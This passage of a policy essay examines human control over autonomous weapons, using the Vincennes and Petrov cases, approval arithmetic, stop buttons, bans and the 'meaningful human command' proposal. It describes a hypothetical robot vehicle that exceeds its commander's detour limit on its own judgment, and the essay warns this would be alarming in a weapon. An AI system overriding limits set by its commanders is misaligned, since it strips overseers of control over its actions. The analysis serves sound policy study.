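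Soldiers don't always trust machines. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical dilemmas, no participant who received a robot's advice reported following it blindly, and several doubted that a computer could understand morality. However, people may be warier of a machine's moral advice than of its ability to identify objects, and those who defer to a machine often don't notice it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that a system's interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

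### The *Vincennes* and Petrov

People can also make fatal mistakes while their machines work properly. The USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. When the airliner took off, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and American intelligence had warned of an unusual attack around that weekend. The airliner had left an airfield that Iran's air force also used, and it was flying towards the ship. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire after he learned of the possible threat.

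A crew member had identified the aircraft as an F-14 fighter, possibly because he picked up a signal from another plane. One officer suggested it might be an airliner, but nobody else in the control room challenged the identification. Another crew member then reported the aircraft was descending when it was climbing. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports. The correct information was on the ship's screens, and at least one other American ship nearby interpreted it correctly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame*.

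Kahn and colleagues treat the case as an example of people wrongly rejecting a machine's advice, writing that the ship's Aegis system identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew overruled it. The official investigation doesn't support this. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis had collected accurate data but was never advertised as able to identify types of aircraft. People had to identify the aircraft, and they did it badly under pressure. Crowe recommended better displays, including one to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

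Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who dismissed a false missile alarm in 1983, had several advantages over Rogers. He was not under fire. According to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the man who saved the world, dies at 77* (2017), he had learned to expect an all-out American attack, so five missiles seemed too few, and he didn't completely trust the satellite system because it was fairly new. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground-based radar, which would have detected real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

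Petrov's decision was still brave. The National Park Service notes that the alarm came three weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, so tension was high. According to the National Security Archive, Petrov later said that if he had reported an attack, "nobody would have said a word against it". He could relax only after about 23 minutes, when the missiles should have landed.

The *Vincennes* crew expected an attack and misread accurate data as confirming one. Petrov expected a real attack to be much larger than the one reported, so he dismissed the false warning. Human judgment can therefore correct a machine's error or introduce a new one. It is more likely to help when a person has time, a reason to doubt the first report and a second source of information, but a rule that merely puts someone in charge doesn't guarantee any of these.

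### How long 10,000 approvals would take

Suppose an army plans 10,000 strikes and a person must approve each one. At 20 seconds each, the approvals would take about 56 hours of work, which seven people could finish in one eight-hour shift. At ten minutes each, they would take about 1,667 hours, and finishing in one shift would require about 208 people.

| Time per approval | Total time | Eight-hour shifts | Shifts if two people check each strike |
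|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 56 hours | 7 | 14 |
| 1 minute | 167 hours | 21 | 42 |
| 10 minutes | 1,667 hours | 208 | 417 |

Israeli intelligence officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such short checks were probably wrong. Even if they were, an approval rule with no minimum time would hardly slow a massacre, because seven willing officers spending 20 seconds on each target could authorise 10,000 strikes in about eight hours.

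Longer checks would limit the damage even if the approvers noticed nothing wrong. If a software fault made every strike hit the wrong target and the army took an hour to discover it, seven people spending 20 seconds on each strike could approve 1,260 wrongful strikes in that time. At ten minutes per strike, they could approve only 42.

Careful approval takes fewer people than it might seem. The same seven officers could approve 10,000 strikes in about 30 days, spending ten minutes on each. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, and ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would have taken 21 people a single shift. Ten minutes might not have been enough to discover that one of the sites was a school, but judging by these figures, a large army can't easily claim it lacks the staff to look. It would need many more people to approve thousands of strikes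 at short notice, which is also when a shared fault or a criminal order could kill the most people.

Approval therefore limits the scale of killing only if it takes time and many people, and software is reducing both. Kahn and colleagues describe how 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Much of that work was probably drudgery, and having fewer tired staff may reduce mistakes. But a smaller cell also has far fewer people who might notice a bad target or refuse to process it.

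A rule could prevent this by setting a minimum time for each approval or a maximum number of approvals per officer per shift. At ten minutes each, an officer could make at most 48 approvals in an eight-hour shift. Neither the Pentagon's directive nor the Geneva text sets either limit. Missile defence would need an exemption, because an incoming missile can arrive in 90 seconds.

### Stop buttons, limits and reviews

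An army could instead let weapons attack by themselves while a supervisor watches with a stop button. If something goes wrong, the number of attacks before the weapons stop is the rate of attack multiplied by the supervisor's reaction time. If a swarm makes one attack per second and the supervisor needs two minutes to recognise the problem and stop the swarm, it will make 120 attacks in that time.

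Two minutes may be optimistic. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, an article on drones that accompany crewed fighter jets, cites research finding that some existing weapons operate so fast that their controllers feel overwhelmed. It also warns that a pilot supervising drones in combat might overlook a civilian aircraft wrongly listed as a threat. In his history of Patriot for CNAS (2017), John Hawley emphasises how hard it is to prepare people to supervise a machine that does most of the work. Supervisors have to stay alert through hours in which nothing goes wrong, then understand a crisis within seconds.

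Limits on area, time and the number of attacks don't depend on anyone's alertness. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) uses the phrase "finger on the button" for the Pentagon's rule that a weapon must stop or consult an operator if it can't finish its attacks in time. The phrase overstates the human control involved, because only a timer can stop a drone that has lost its link. But the timer still works under jamming, so it protects against accidents better than a supervisor who can't reach the weapon.

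A commander who wants a massacre can set a larger area and a higher number. Physical limits, such as a small battery and warhead, are harder to change, but they help most when fleet size is also limited.

Reviewing weapons before they are fielded helps prevent some accidents but does little to prevent mass murder. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether new weapons comply with the law, but a weapon with lawful uses, such as a rifle, passes even if someone could use it to commit a crime.

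Under command responsibility, military commanders can be criminally liable for atrocities by their forces that they should have prevented. Fear of punishment might make a careless officer more careful, and it might deter a general who expects the government to fall. But clear human responsibility doesn't guarantee punishment. Everyone knew who on the *Vincennes* had given the order to fire, but the Pentagon cleared the captain and crew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

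### Bans and controls on supply

A ban on weapons that target people would work much earlier, when governments decide what to buy. A leader who suddenly orders a massacre can't use weapons the army never acquired. The ban would be weaker if the army owned similar drones for hunting vehicles, because new software might convert them to target people. A government could also withdraw from the treaty. But either step would take time and might warn potential victims and other countries.

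Such a ban might be popular. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed another 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. Of six military uses of AI, fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. But the survey didn't ask about a treaty, and people were fairly open to most of the other uses, including some lethal ones.

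Non-state groups would not consider themselves bound by a treaty. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes arms control talks and new norms as critical but "unlikely to stop motivated non-state actors from conducting attacks". That is right about groups that can build their own weapons, but less convincing for large attacks if, as Russell argues, a group could get thousands of weapons only by buying or stealing them from a mass producer. A ban would leave fewer weapons to steal, and controls on production and transfer would make them harder to buy, though neither would stop attacks with a few home-made drones.

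No study has compared all these controls, so the ratings in this table are judgments based on the evidence and arguments rather than measurements.

| Control | Government orders a massacre | Non-state group attacks | Accident | Rapid escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each strike | Some help if it takes many people, who may refuse or leak the plan | None, because the group ignores the rule | Strong if approvers have time and independent evidence | Strong, but too slow for missile defence |
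| Supervision with a stop button | Little, because those who gave the order control the button | None | Some, if the link works and someone notices in time | Little, because fighting may outpace the supervisor |
| Limits on area, time and number of attacks | Little, because commanders can change the settings | Little, unless limits are physical and hard to remove | Strong, because limits work without a link | Some, because weapons stop when they reach the limit |
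| Review before fielding | Little, because a reliable weapon can carry out a criminal order | None for home-made weapons | Some, for faults that testers anticipate | Little, because testers can't examine the enemy's software |
| Command responsibility | Little while the leader expects to stay in power | Little, because members may expect to die or escape | Some, because officers have a reason to take care | Little, because punishment comes too late |
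| Ban on weapons that target people | Some, if the army has none when the order comes | Some, because there are fewer to buy or steal | Some, though airliners and convoys remain at risk | Little, because weapons can still attack ships and aircraft |
| Controls on production and transfer | Some for governments that import weapons, little for those that make them | Strongest of these controls, though not against small attacks | Little, except by keeping fleets smaller | Little between countries that make their own |

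Most of the controls that the table shows as effective against accidents are ineffective against non-state groups, and vice versa, so a government that adopted only the controls suited to its own forces would do little to prevent mass killing by terrorists.

### Replacing "control" with "command"

Some military researchers think demanding control over each weapon is a mistake. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Adam Hepworth and three colleagues at Australian institutions propose replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They base the idea on mission command, which many Western armies practice. A commander explains the purpose of an operation and how much risk is acceptable, then lets subordinates decide how to carry it out.

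Hepworth and colleagues argue that constant control needs a radio link that an enemy can jam, and that waiting for a person to intervene sacrifices the speed that makes armies want autonomous machines. They also think demanding constant control is self-contradictory, since an army that controls every action of an autonomous weapon gains little from its autonomy. They want to hold people accountable through the chain of command, as armies already do when a general delegates a task to a captain.

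Their worked example is a robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a route, tells the vehicle to favour concealment over speed, and orders it to report any detour that would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour. The vehicle's report doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the decision partway through, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

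This behaviour is good in an ambulance but would be alarming in a weapon. The vehicle exceeded a limit when nobody could stop it, because its software gave more weight to the purpose of the mission. If a drone treated its search area the same way, it might follow a suspected missile launcher into a town after losing contact with its operators. Meaningful human command would have to treat limits on force as absolute to be safe for weapons, which would remove some of the flexibility that Hepworth and colleagues want.

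Under the proposed system of rules and training, designers would shape a machine's decisions with constraints and preferences. The system "does not attempt to predict the actions of the machine agent", because prediction may sometimes be impossible. The Red Cross would ban weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict, so a weapon that met the proposed standard for command might still be banned under the Red Cross proposal.

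Kate Devitt had used the phrase earlier for a stricter arrangement. In her 2023 paper, also called *Meaningful Human Command*, commanders would write advance directives setting out what a weapon may do in different situations, much as patients record which treatments they would accept if they could no longer speak. The directives would leave investigators a record of what the commander authorised, but they couldn't cover a situation that nobody had foreseen.

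Command realistically describes how a missile defence system works, and either version could help courts decide who was responsible for an attack. But neither does much to prevent a deliberate massacre. Human subordinates under mission command can question the purpose of an order or refuse it, but Hepworth and colleagues give their machines no comparable role. They also envisage a machine that divides its mission into parts and delegates them to other machines. One person could then direct a whole swarm without involving anyone else who might object.

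### When the person in control wants the killing

Human control does not by itself prevent a massacre that the person in control wants. A president who orders one has exercised judgment, and an officer who carefully approves each victim has kept meaningful control. Better control could make the killing more thorough by preventing mistakes that would have spared people. Requiring a single commander's approval therefore would not stop a commander who wants a massacre, however good the commander's training, displays and information.

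The usual reply is that requiring approval from many independent people restores the chance of refusal. The protection this gives depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose a government plans 10,000 unlawful strikes and one approver in ten will not take part. If the other nine take over that person's work, all 10,000 strikes go ahead. If a refusal permanently cancels a strike, 9,000 go ahead. If each strike also needs three independent approvals, the number falls to 10,000 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 7,290.

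| Share of approvers who refuse | Strikes that go ahead with one approval each | Strikes that go ahead with three approvals each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 7,290 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| 80% | 2,000 | 80 |

Requiring more approvals therefore helps most when many people would already refuse. Historically, too, refusal has protected people best when soldiers identified with the crowd in front of them. If the victims belong to a minority that most approvers despise, requiring three signatures would save some lives but would not prevent a massacre.

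These figures also hold only if the government can't choose its approvers. It could replace people who refused, as the Chinese army did in 1989. Approvers would be more independent if some belonged to another service or reported to a court or parliament, but a dictator who controls all those institutions would still find three willing people. The reply is therefore strongest in a country where a leader wants to carry out a mass killing but has not yet filled the armed forces with loyalists.

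A leader might also switch off the approval requirement. If it is only a software setting, one technician might be able to do this. If the weapons had separate firing circuits, like those Russell proposes for piloted drones, the government would have to rebuild them, which would take longer and involve more people who could object or warn others. Even people who lack the courage to refuse might leak a plan, and a plan is harder to keep secret among 208 people than among seven.

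Requiring human approval won't prevent a massacre if the approvers don't know they are taking part in one. A government could label its victims as militants and give each officer 48 of them to check, so that no officer saw the whole list. An officer who trusted the labels would have no reason to refuse. Automation bias, which can keep approvers from preventing accidents, could then also help a deliberate killing succeed. To have a real chance of refusing, approvers would need independent evidence of who each target was, and some of them would need to see the whole list.
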